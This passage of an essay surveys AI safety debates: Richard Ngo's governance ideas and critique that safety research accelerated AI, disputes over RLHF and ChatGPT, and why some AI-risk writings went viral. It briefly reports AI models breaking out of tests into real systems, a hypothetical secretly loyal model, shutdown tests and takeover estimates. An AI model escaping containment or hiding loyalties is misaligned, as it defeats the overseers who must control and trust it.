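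If open models looked like catching up, Ngo would require developers to wait for a fixed period before publishing weights, so that others could use the model to strengthen their defences. He wants a fixed period because an open-ended review could get delayed by bureaucracy or serve special interests. The delay works if defenders can fix the problem in time. If no defence exists, the delay only postpones the danger, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Ngo says almost everyone agrees that we should be very careful with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, but he doesn't say who should decide that a model is too dangerous to publish.

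### The institutions he hasn't designed

Of Ngo's writings, his outline for AI governance comes closest to describing institutions. He asks how the US government could have observers inside the major labs report to a central regulator, without giving that regulator the means or motive to attack its political opponents. He expects the answer to involve giving elected officials more information, so that they can object if the executive branch misbehaves. He also wants the United States and China to recognise that AI will strengthen rogue states and worsen conflicts inside both countries more than it helps either against the other. They would then be in what he calls a "race to stay standing", which would give them a reason to cooperate.

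He calls the outline very vague and says he spends relatively little time on it. It doesn't specify who would appoint the observers, who could dismiss them, or what they could do besides report.

Suppose an observer discovers that a lab is training a model to be secretly loyal to the president. If the regulator belongs to the executive branch, the president can pressure it or replace its head. Congress could hold hearings, but the president's party may control it, and members who privately object may each wait for someone else to speak first. A court could order the lab to stop if someone had the right to sue and the judge ruled before the model was in use.

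## Richard Ngo's account of how safety research sped up AI

Ngo's distrust of people with power over AI extends to safety researchers, including himself. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026), a post in a series on the history of alignment, he argues that people who set out to make AI safe did much of the work that made it more capable, and that their colleagues almost never objected.

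### Pragmatic alignment and pessimization

According to Ngo, the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do), so researchers could justify capabilities work by arguing that it would help alignment even more. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to refer to the people who made or accepted such arguments and were committed to almost never calling out their misuse. He calls a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

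He thinks these arguments are easy to abuse because the future could go many ways, so anyone who wants a job at an AI company can find a scenario in which taking it reduces risk. Colleagues could have pushed back, but they were afraid to criticise powerful people and tended to assume good faith. Ngo recently found that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post on this subject, and thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. A commenter who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 described similar pressure there, saying that staff coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and that changing this took months of internal lobbying.

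Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he can't reliably make the predictions needed to judge that. But he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and that nobody should trust a community that fails to hold such people to account.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Around 2018, researchers had several ideas for supervising AI systems too capable for a person to check alone. Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI proposed debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person works with several AI assistants on a question too hard for any one of them. A new model learns to imitate the team, then serves as the assistant in the next round.

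Such methods need models that can learn from expensive human judgements. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he worked on RLHF partly to make these more ambitious methods possible. He also thought researchers would learn more about RLHF's failures by building it than by arguing about them.

Ngo replies that the engineering soon became disconnected from the theory, and that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. RLHF went from toy environments to language models and led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on supervision, and neither got far. Christiano partly concedes this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He finds one argument against RLHF's impact most compelling, that most of the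 follow-up work didn't do very well on GPT-3.

Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, pushed to scale up OpenAI's language models, partly for safety reasons. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

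In 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling the people involved that this was obviously a bad argument.

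WebGPT already answered questions and used RLHF, and Ngo believes ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This is good evidence that work done in the name of safety contributed to ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about the decision to release ChatGPT, since Ngo doesn't remember whether or how the team justified the release on safety grounds.

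### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's leaders at first gave language models relatively little attention, because they expected AGI to come from agents that learn in simulated worlds. That changed after Irving arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had doubted that this would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

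Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts they were sincere, because safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later applied reinforcement learning to their language models. But someone could sincerely think that a language model with a little reinforcement learning was safer than an agent trained only by reinforcement learning.

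Anthropic's first paper presented building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as tackling alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd because the company had to invent the assistant before it could align it. But he gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

Safety-minded researchers therefore helped build early chatbots at all three companies. This is Ngo's best answer to the excuse that someone else would have done the work anyway, because that person was often a researcher at another lab who had the same worries and made the same excuse.

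### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano published his defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because models that imitated good examples did nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment.

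Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

Ngo's main evidence against this is InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that its labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When Ngo quotes this result, he adds in brackets that the larger model had also learned from examples, and his argument depends on that addition. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, the result shows that training a model to follow instructions can help more than making it much bigger. It doesn't show that RLHF was necessary, because InstructGPT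 had learned from written examples as well as through RLHF.

Beth Barnes of METR also objected that the small model probably did so well partly because OpenAI had trained it to please its labelers. Ngo at first thought this made little difference to such a large gap, but accepted that correcting for it could shrink the gap a lot. He still found it suspicious that Christiano's post didn't mention the result.

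Two other OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. However, the newer model may also have had better training data, and some people would count the older one's use of human ratings as a form of RLHF. One commenter had been unimpressed by conversations with the older model, but found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

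Habryka and Ngo also cite Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which often behaved bizarrely. They believe it had no RLHF, but Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. A fair test would have released two versions of ChatGPT with the same underlying model and interface, one trained only on examples and the other also with RLHF. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better, but without such a test, nobody can say whether ChatGPT would have flopped if it had been trained only on examples.

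Even if RLHF was essential, its effect on when AGI arrives depends on how much ChatGPT mattered. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. When ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

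Ngo, writing after more than three years of rapid growth in AI investment, calls ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. But ChatGPT isn't responsible for all of that growth if something else would soon have started it. Christiano expected GPT-4's release to get people's attention if ChatGPT hadn't. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most that long. Christiano later made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

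### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers defended faster progress as a way to avoid sudden jumps later. They wanted to reduce the overhang, meaning the unused resources, such as chips or money, that developers could quickly put into AI. Christiano wrote that it would be significantly better if training transformative AI cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion, because a field that has been spending little can speed up abruptly.

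Suppose AI needs 30 times as much effective compute to go from nearly dangerous to dangerous, and better algorithms triple effective compute every year. If companies are already using all the chips they can get, this takes about 3.1 years. If they can suddenly use ten times as many chips, algorithms only have to provide the remaining threefold gain, which takes one year. Using up the overhang early therefore gives safety researchers about two more years with nearly dangerous systems, when their work is probably most useful, but it also makes those systems arrive sooner.

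Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed something else would hold back the rest. Impressive systems also attract investment. In the example, if investors respond to early progress by paying for ten times as many chips, the overhang returns and the two extra years are lost. A commenter named Lukas, who defends the overhang argument, accepts that this effect could undermine it.

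Ngo also points out that Christiano and other safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. If so, a shortage of chips might never have provided the protection they were counting on. Lukas replies that this improvement would still be slower if it began earlier, when there were fewer chips. Another commenter thinks it will probably coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips, which would make the early push very badly timed. That objection is serious, given how much the largest American cloud companies are now spending.

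Ngo remembers Altman making the overhang argument to him in person in 2022 or 2023. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have added to the supposedly dangerous supply of hardware. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but the plan shows that concern about an overhang wasn't limiting his ambitions.

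### Whether Situational Awareness belongs in the story

Ngo includes Aschenbrenner among the safety people who sped up AI. He cites a $400 million investment that Aschenbrenner's fund, also called Situational Awareness, made to ease a bottleneck in chip production. A commenter objected that Aschenbrenner can't be pessimizing, because he openly wants the United States to move faster. Ngo answered that Aschenbrenner was a central member of the safety community, and so was the fund's research director, the early AI risk writer Carl Shulman.

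Those connections show that the safety community helped produce *Situational Awareness*, but not that Aschenbrenner deceived himself, as Ngo believes he did. The commenter quoted passages in which Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead would make the world safer, and noted that he expects people to muddle through on alignment. Someone with those beliefs could recommend a race in good faith, even if they were badly wrong.

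### The critics' replies

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, gave one of the most useful responses. He says he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and should change course if those choices made things worse. But he thinks Ngo counts the harm and assumes the benefits were close to zero. Today's models usually don't cause the havoc they could, and people can read much of their reasoning. Marks thinks safety researchers deserve some credit for this. He also thinks it made sense to study RLHF before debate, since otherwise nobody could tell whether debate added anything. He agrees with Ngo that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect.

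Ngo replied that many things have gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He can't prove this, because that would require knowing how AI would have developed without the safety researchers. Lukas concluded that Ngo has to estimate the harm before he can use it to discredit anyone. Ngo responds by treating arguments that depend on such unknowable alternatives as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by being willing to criticise an employer publicly. Lukas thinks that rule would exclude too many good plans. It would also judge a researcher's argument by their reputation for courage, which doesn't determine whether the argument is right.

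Others argued that restraint would have achieved little. One critic, in a comment and a separate post, asked how a more outspoken community would have won at OpenAI. The post lists six struggles over the company, including the departures of Elon Musk and Amodei and the attempt to fire Altman, and counts only two victories for the safety side. Another commenter thought that, because other organisations were already scaling up their models, safety researchers had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, though even two years would be a large effect.

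Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, complained that an earlier post in Ngo's series was too kind to MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky founded. MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. Ngo replied that the plan began with theory, so it would have failed without doing much harm. That may be true, but Ngo distrusts this kind of claim about an alternative history when other people make it.

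Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees with much of Ngo's history but points out that nobody gets credit for work they choose not to do. In early 2023 his group in Prague saw that language models would improve if they were given space to write out their reasoning, and it published nothing about this. For the next few years the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI, got attention partly because he had worked there, and few people would have heard of him if he had been wise enough never to join.

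### Influence and motive

Ngo's evidence about influence is fairly strong. It includes named people, papers and products, and Hassabis and Mallaby independently support parts of it. The line between safety and capabilities is blurred. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported that about half of those tested were highly correlated with general capability.

The evidence about motive is much weaker. Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which had alerted many academics to the possibility of AGI. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, which he had inferred from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author.

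A similar problem affects Ngo's view that money, prestige and closeness to power distorted people's judgement. Lukas noted that Christiano left OpenAI to work at a small research nonprofit, which is surprising if those were his main motives. Ngo replied that people often gain less from a lab after a few years, so leaving fits his theory too. But if his theory fits both staying and leaving, neither is evidence of Christiano's motives.

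Ngo says prestige and power were a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI. During the discussion, a commenter showed that Yudkowsky, often a harsh critic of OpenAI, had praised an early follow-up paper on RLHF for measuring how the method breaks down when engineers push it too far. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight.

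### Christiano's board seat

Ngo's criticism became more personal when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. Ngo wrote that he was "sad and disappointed" and expected the appointment mainly to help OpenAI deflect criticism. The appointment came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and, by Ngo's account, days after the public learned that OpenAI had hidden details of earlier breakouts from outside investigators. Ngo thought it was irresponsible for Christiano, whose judgement so many people rely on, to take a position that would bias how he talked about such incidents.

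Ngo gave up his membership of Constellation, dissociating himself from the strategy of the groups based there, which include METR, Redwood Research and Christiano's research centre. He considers Christiano the closest thing these groups have to a leader. He cut a condemnation of Christiano from an earlier draft because he thinks Christiano is far more morally serious than the executives at OpenAI or Anthropic.

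Christiano wrote that he joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it rose to the occasion, and he hoped his expertise would help its safety committee. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ngo called the statement bland and said it expressed only excitement about OpenAI, which isn't quite fair given that warning. But Christiano did not mention any specific misconduct, which was what Ngo most wanted.

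Ngo said he would think better of the appointment if Christiano made strong commitments to openness and showed he was willing to lose the seat over them. Christiano has since been more outspoken than Ngo feared. In November he publicly criticised OpenAI's security when he called for a halt to work on better algorithms. But he made the same criticism of Anthropic and was speaking as a private citizen. He would face a harder test if he learned of something that OpenAI alone had done and wanted to keep quiet, and outsiders might never find out how he responded.

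## Why some pieces reached wide audiences and others did not

Most writing by Brundage, Christiano, Adler and Ngo has reached a small, specialised audience, while a few works by other people who left the same companies have reached millions. The quality of the arguments explains little of this difference. Christiano gave his most detailed breakdown of possible catastrophes in a 2023 forum post, but he made headlines three years later for one rough number from a podcast.

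### The available figures

The table gives the best public measure of audience for each of the main works. It also includes Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation announcement because it drew far more attention than any of the essays.

| Work | Form and place | Published | Best public measure | Date of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Essays on their own website | June 2024 | No reader count | – |
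| *AI 2027* | Scenario on its own website | April 2025 | Almost a million visitors | A few weeks after launch |
| 80,000 Hours' video about *AI 2027* | YouTube | Summer 2025 | 8.9 million views | December 2025 |
| Christiano's *My views on "doom"* | Forum post | April 2023 | No reader count | – |
| Brundage's resignation post | Newsletter | October 2024 | No reader count, some press coverage | October 2024 |
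| Adler's essays on competition | Newsletter | April and May 2025 | 8 and 11 likes | About August 2025 |
| Adler's first two tests of ChatGPT | Newsletter | May and June 2025 | 38 and 33 likes | About August 2025 |
| Adler's opinion essay | The New York Times | October 2025 | No reader count | – |
| Ngo's *What just happened?* | Forum post | August 2026 | No reader count | – |
| Coxon's resignation | Thread on X | September 2026 | 169 million views of the first post | 13 September 2026 |
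| Christiano's lecture and interview | Public lecture and podcast | November 2026 | No total, at least five news articles | November 2026 |

These measures aren't comparable. A website visitor may leave after a few seconds. YouTube counts a view only when someone starts the video, while X counts one when a post appears on a user's screen. Most newsletter readers never click the like button, so Adler certainly had many more than 38 readers.

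Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 19 times as many as the video about *AI 2027*, but only about twice as many likes. By December 2025 people had watched the video for 1.4 million hours, according to 80,000 Hours, or a little over nine minutes per view. The post is 39 words long and takes about ten seconds to read, but each view would have had to last half a minute to match the video's total viewing time.

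News reports sometimes miss these distinctions. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure was X's count of views, and one person can view a post several times. Many of those people also did not read past the opening. A later post in the same thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), had 24.1 million views, around a fifth of the first post's count at about that time.

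### How the two famous works spread

*Situational Awareness* is hard to place on any such scale because Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to reach a small number of powerful readers. Fortune (2025) compares his aim to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat whose "Long Telegram" alerted officials in Washington to the Soviet threat. Investors and national security officials passed the essays around, and Ivanka Trump praised them on social media.

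Aschenbrenner published the essays two months after OpenAI fired him. He opened his investment fund and talked to Patel for four hours on a podcast at the same time, and the essays, podcast and fund supported one another. Two friends helped him start the fund: the investor Nat Friedman, who had read one of his blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who had met him at a dinner in 2021. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and its success gave people a new reason to take the essays seriously. When DeepSeek's R1 model frightened investors in January 2025, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

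Few of the ideas in Situational Awareness were new to insiders. A specialist in AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI while Aschenbrenner was there, at first thought, "Oh man, another one." After reading it, he decided that this was the document that would make a general demand action. A former OpenAI researcher attributed its reach mostly to timing, since Aschenbrenner was telling powerful people that America had to beat China when many of them already thought so.

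*AI 2027* also had advantages at launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* noted that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast read, four years later, like a slightly garbled history of the period. The New York Times had covered his break with OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worked on the scenario, so the team already had a well-known writer to promote it.

Within weeks of publication, members of the *AI 2027* team had appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI. The team counted 166,000 views of an interview with Patel. It also gave critics a reason to stay involved by offering them bets. Jan Kulveit, one of the first to accept, bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Another reader wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a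 conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Writing an alternative to a dated story is much easier than writing one to a general argument about readiness, because a reader can change one event and work out what follows.

### Whether the story made the difference

80,000 Hours expected its video about *AI 2027* to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but it got at least 178 times as many. The organization attributes this partly to the story, which kept people watching, as well as to the presenter, the cinematic look and constant testing of titles and thumbnails.

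A second video from the same team, about Elon Musk's xAI chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", provides a rough comparison. It had the same presenter and a similar total cost (about $174,000 against $160,000), but it had 2.7 million views by December 2025. Part of the difference is age, since the *AI 2027* video had been out for three months longer, though by then both were getting few new views. Other people's videos about *AI 2027* also did unusually well. One from the BBC World Service was an outlier success, and one from a smaller YouTube channel got about eight times the channel's usual audience. So the scenario itself seems to attract viewers, whoever presents it.

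It is less clear that the *AI 2027* video reached more people because it told a story. The Grok video also told a story, and people watched more of it on average (35% of its length, against 29%). 80,000 Hours thinks the Grok video had a weaker ending and that people found it less shareable. About 4% of the *AI 2027* video's traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the Grok video, but YouTube's recommendations and search results supplied nearly all the viewers of both.

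Research on narrative persuasion suggests that stories have a moderate effect on what people believe. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*, combined experiments that compared people exposed to a story with people who weren't. Across 37 comparisons with about 7,400 participants, the correlation between exposure and believing what the story implied was 0.17. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who got the story will hold the belief more strongly about 60% of the time. The meta-analysis didn't measure whether a story persuades better than a plain argument, or how many people will choose to read it.

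Stories also have the drawback that they can leave out the argument, which was Matt Reardon's main criticism of the *AI 2027* video. A viewer can finish it with a vivid picture of an AI takeover but without knowing which assumption the forecast depends on most. Some commenters still challenged assumptions, such as the contest between the United States and China or the idea that language models can reach superintelligence at all.

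Well-known supporters seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Hank Green, a very popular YouTuber, told his followers to watch the Grok video twice, and 80,000 Hours noticed no effect on its views. 80,000 Hours promoted the *AI 2027* video in its own newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people, but even if all of them had watched, they would have supplied less than 6% of the views. Newsletter readers may still have helped by giving YouTube an early sign that people liked the video. The share of people who clicked on it then rose as YouTube showed it to strangers.

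### The same authors in different places

Comparing one author's work in different places removes some of the differences in reputation and ability. Adler's newsletter offers the most detail. The 12 posts he published there between April and mid-August 2025 had between 3 and 38 likes each. His two tests of ChatGPT got the most likes. A post with personal news and the story of how he got into AI safety came next (27 likes), followed by one about an afternoon he spent playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation (20). His essays on competition, which deal with much larger stakes, got fewer likes than most of the other posts.

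These readers seem to have preferred posts about something Adler had done to posts about what governments and companies ought to do. Fear alone didn't attract them, since a post warning of widely available AI that could help people build biological weapons got only 3 likes. Small differences in likes aren't meaningful, and the number of subscribers may have changed over those months, but the gap between 38 and 8 is probably too large to be chance.

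Adler's New York Times essay must have reached many people who would never subscribe to a newsletter about AI safety. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the newspaper, because the subject and timing were also different. The essay responded to a recent announcement by Altman, and the Times had already told Allan Brooks's story. Journalists had also been covering Adler's newsletter before the essay appeared. TechCrunch reported his shutdown test in June, although the post had only a few dozen likes. Adler could therefore reach a large audience through the Times or through press coverage of his newsletter. For both, a concrete result about a product with hundreds of millions of users helped more than a large subscriber list.

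Futurism built its article about Brundage's long resignation post around one quotable sentence, in which he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and called it a bold declaration. The article reported his view that AGI comes in levels but left out his distinction between being ready now and being on track. That distinction makes the sentence much less of an accusation.

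His job title probably helped as well. When a senior adviser for AGI readiness says that nobody is ready for AGI, a journalist has a complete story in one sentence. The research agenda took up much more of the post and had no such sentence, though it would have been more useful to anyone trying to prepare the world for AGI.

In 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future at 46%. In November 2026 he said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. This much lower figure made headlines, so the size of the number clearly didn't determine how much attention it got. A risk in the next year is more frightening than a larger risk with no date, and the estimate also came after the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

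By then Christiano was also on OpenAI's board. Three of the five news articles on his lecture and interview, including Constantin's, began their headlines with "OpenAI board member". Constantin noted directly under the headline that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, but his title still made it news. Someone who had never heard of him would immediately see why it matters that an OpenAI director fears a takeover, but would need several sentences to learn why the opinion of the head of a small research nonprofit is worth having.

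### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was neither a director nor a well-known researcher. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call the safety work fake.

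The first post had more than 115 million views when Coxon spoke to Axios about a day later (the interview is in Mills (2026), *Scoop*). By 13 September it had 169 million, according to paddo (2026), *I Agree With Jacob*. About two-thirds of its views in those five days came within the first day or so, so its reach has to be explained mostly by what had happened by then.

Earlier resignations drew far fewer views than Coxon's post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation post of May 2024 and about a million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, published by The Deep Dive, reports more than seven million for Sharma's letter. The two counts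 may come from different dates. Even by the higher count, Coxon's post had more than 20 times as many views as Sharma's letter.

The wording can't explain a difference that large. Adler used nearly the same image when he called the AGI race a "very risky gamble" in January 2025, but Lichtenberg doesn't include him among the notable earlier warnings. Seniority doesn't explain it either. Sutskever and Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had both left their companies amid concerns about safety, and either would have been a more authoritative source. Critics used Coxon's short time at Anthropic against him. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon told Mills it was four months.

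He also gave up his shares in Anthropic, because employees must stay six months to own any and he left two months short of that. This makes it harder to dismiss him as promoting his company, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Losing the shares probably did little to spread the original post, because he explained the loss to Mills after the post had already passed 115 million views.

### Insiders who agreed

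Paddo, a technology blogger, thinks Coxon reached a wide audience because of the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two of his colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Paddo says that when earlier researchers resigned, those still at the company mostly kept quiet.

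The timing of Hubinger's reply fits this explanation. Stanciuc quoted it in an article published less than eight hours after Coxon's thread began, so it was available for most of the first day. Journalists could also quote a number from it and attribute that number to a serving manager. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was unsurprised by the resignation, since former lab employees had made such claims before, but was shocked by the replies. On 13 September Dario Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but most of the views had come in by then.

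However, people who work at AI companies may have replied because the thread was already spreading. A researcher has little reason to risk annoying an employer over a post that hardly anyone has seen. Testing this would require an hourly record of views and replies, to see whether views sped up after Hubinger's reply, but the public totals are not that detailed.

### A public that was ready to listen

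Lichtenberg's explanation is that opinion had turned against the AI industry before Coxon resigned. He cites polls in which 64% of Americans didn't think it was good to build data centres rapidly and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Data centres weren't yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. But people who object to a data centre because of their electricity bill don't necessarily fear extinction. Lichtenberg also dates the turn to February and March 2026, when Sharma resigned and received much less attention.

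Events that summer are a more plausible explanation because they concerned the danger Coxon was describing. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of tests and got into real computer systems. Lab employees then signed their letter to the US government about pacing AI. None of this had happened when Sharma left. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the break-ins and AI's successes in mathematics had made warnings more likely to catch on than before, and that Coxon didn't know this when he posted.

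Some professional preparation also went into the resignation announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before the thread began, and paddo reports that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, came out the same day. Lambert thinks that Coxon had probably asked advocacy groups for help in advance, which he considers normal practice, and that nobody involved knew how far the posts would travel. That seems right, because campaigns routinely arrange exclusives and early support, and almost none of them get 100 million views in a day. Preparation can explain why people noticed the thread in its first hour, but not why it kept spreading.

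### Emotion and luck

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles over three months and recorded which ones made the paper's most-emailed list. After controlling for other influences, such as how prominently the paper had displayed each article, they found that an article one standard deviation angrier than average had 34% higher odds of making the list. The odds were 30% higher for awe and 21% higher for anxiety, but 16% lower for sadness.

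Coxon's thread fits this pattern well. It accused named companies of endangering everyone, which is likely to make readers both angry and anxious. Sharma's letter was sadder and more reflective, and some of the coverage concerned his plan to turn to poetry. But the effects of emotion are far too small to explain the gap on their own. If each standard deviation of anger multiplied a post's audience by 1.34, a post would need to be more than 11 standard deviations angrier than Leike's to get 28 times as many views. This comparison is rough, because the odds of making a newspaper's list aren't the same as views on X, but the error would have to be huge to change the conclusion.

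Cascades can produce much larger differences. Lichtenberg describes Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. In an information cascade, people reasonably give more weight to the fact that many others have endorsed something than to their own judgement. Both can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the fact that Coxon reached a larger audience than Leike isn't evidence about whether either was right.

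An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) gives some idea of how much luck can affect which works become popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they let 14,341 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose independently, while the others were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. In these groups, popular songs became more popular, and it was harder to predict which songs would win. One song that ranked 26th among independent listeners came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but results otherwise varied widely.

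On this view, the break-ins, the accusation and the early replies gave Coxon's thread a much better chance of reaching a wide audience than Sharma's letter had, but they didn't guarantee it 169 million views. If the same week were repeated eight times, the thread would probably do well in most of the repeats and break records in only a few.

### What a dozen cases can support

Six explanations have come up repeatedly: a story, a quotable line or number, a news event, the author's position, a planned launch, and help from well-known people. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations but only about a dozen works to compare. The successful works also tend to have several at once. *AI 2027* had a story, a famous forecaster, a prominent co-writer and many interviews, so nobody can tell from its success which of these were necessary.

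*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are in the comparison because they became famous. Fortune notes that most long essays on AI strategy disappear after a short debate on forums such as LessWrong, and some of those presumably also had good timing and a memorable line. Leaving them out makes the features of the famous works look more effective than they are. A better study would start with every essay that former lab employees published in a given year, record each one's features before anyone knew how widely it was read, and count readers the same way for all of them.

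The comparisons are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. Coxon's thread reached an enormous audience without a story or a senior author, so neither is necessary. Adler's post on biological weapons shows that an alarming subject isn't enough, and the Grok video suggests that endorsement by a famous person may add little. A recent news event is the best-supported explanation, since one preceded Adler's newspaper essay, Christiano's interview and Coxon's thread. Writers can prepare a piece in advance of such an event, though they can't arrange one.

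### Readership and influence

A large audience matters most when an idea needs public support. A handful of people at an AI company can adopt a new internal rule from a document that almost nobody else reads. Responsible scaling policies spread this way, from METR's guide and Christiano's forum post into the practice of leading companies and later into law. But to pass a law that restricts those companies against their will, politicians need to believe that voters care.

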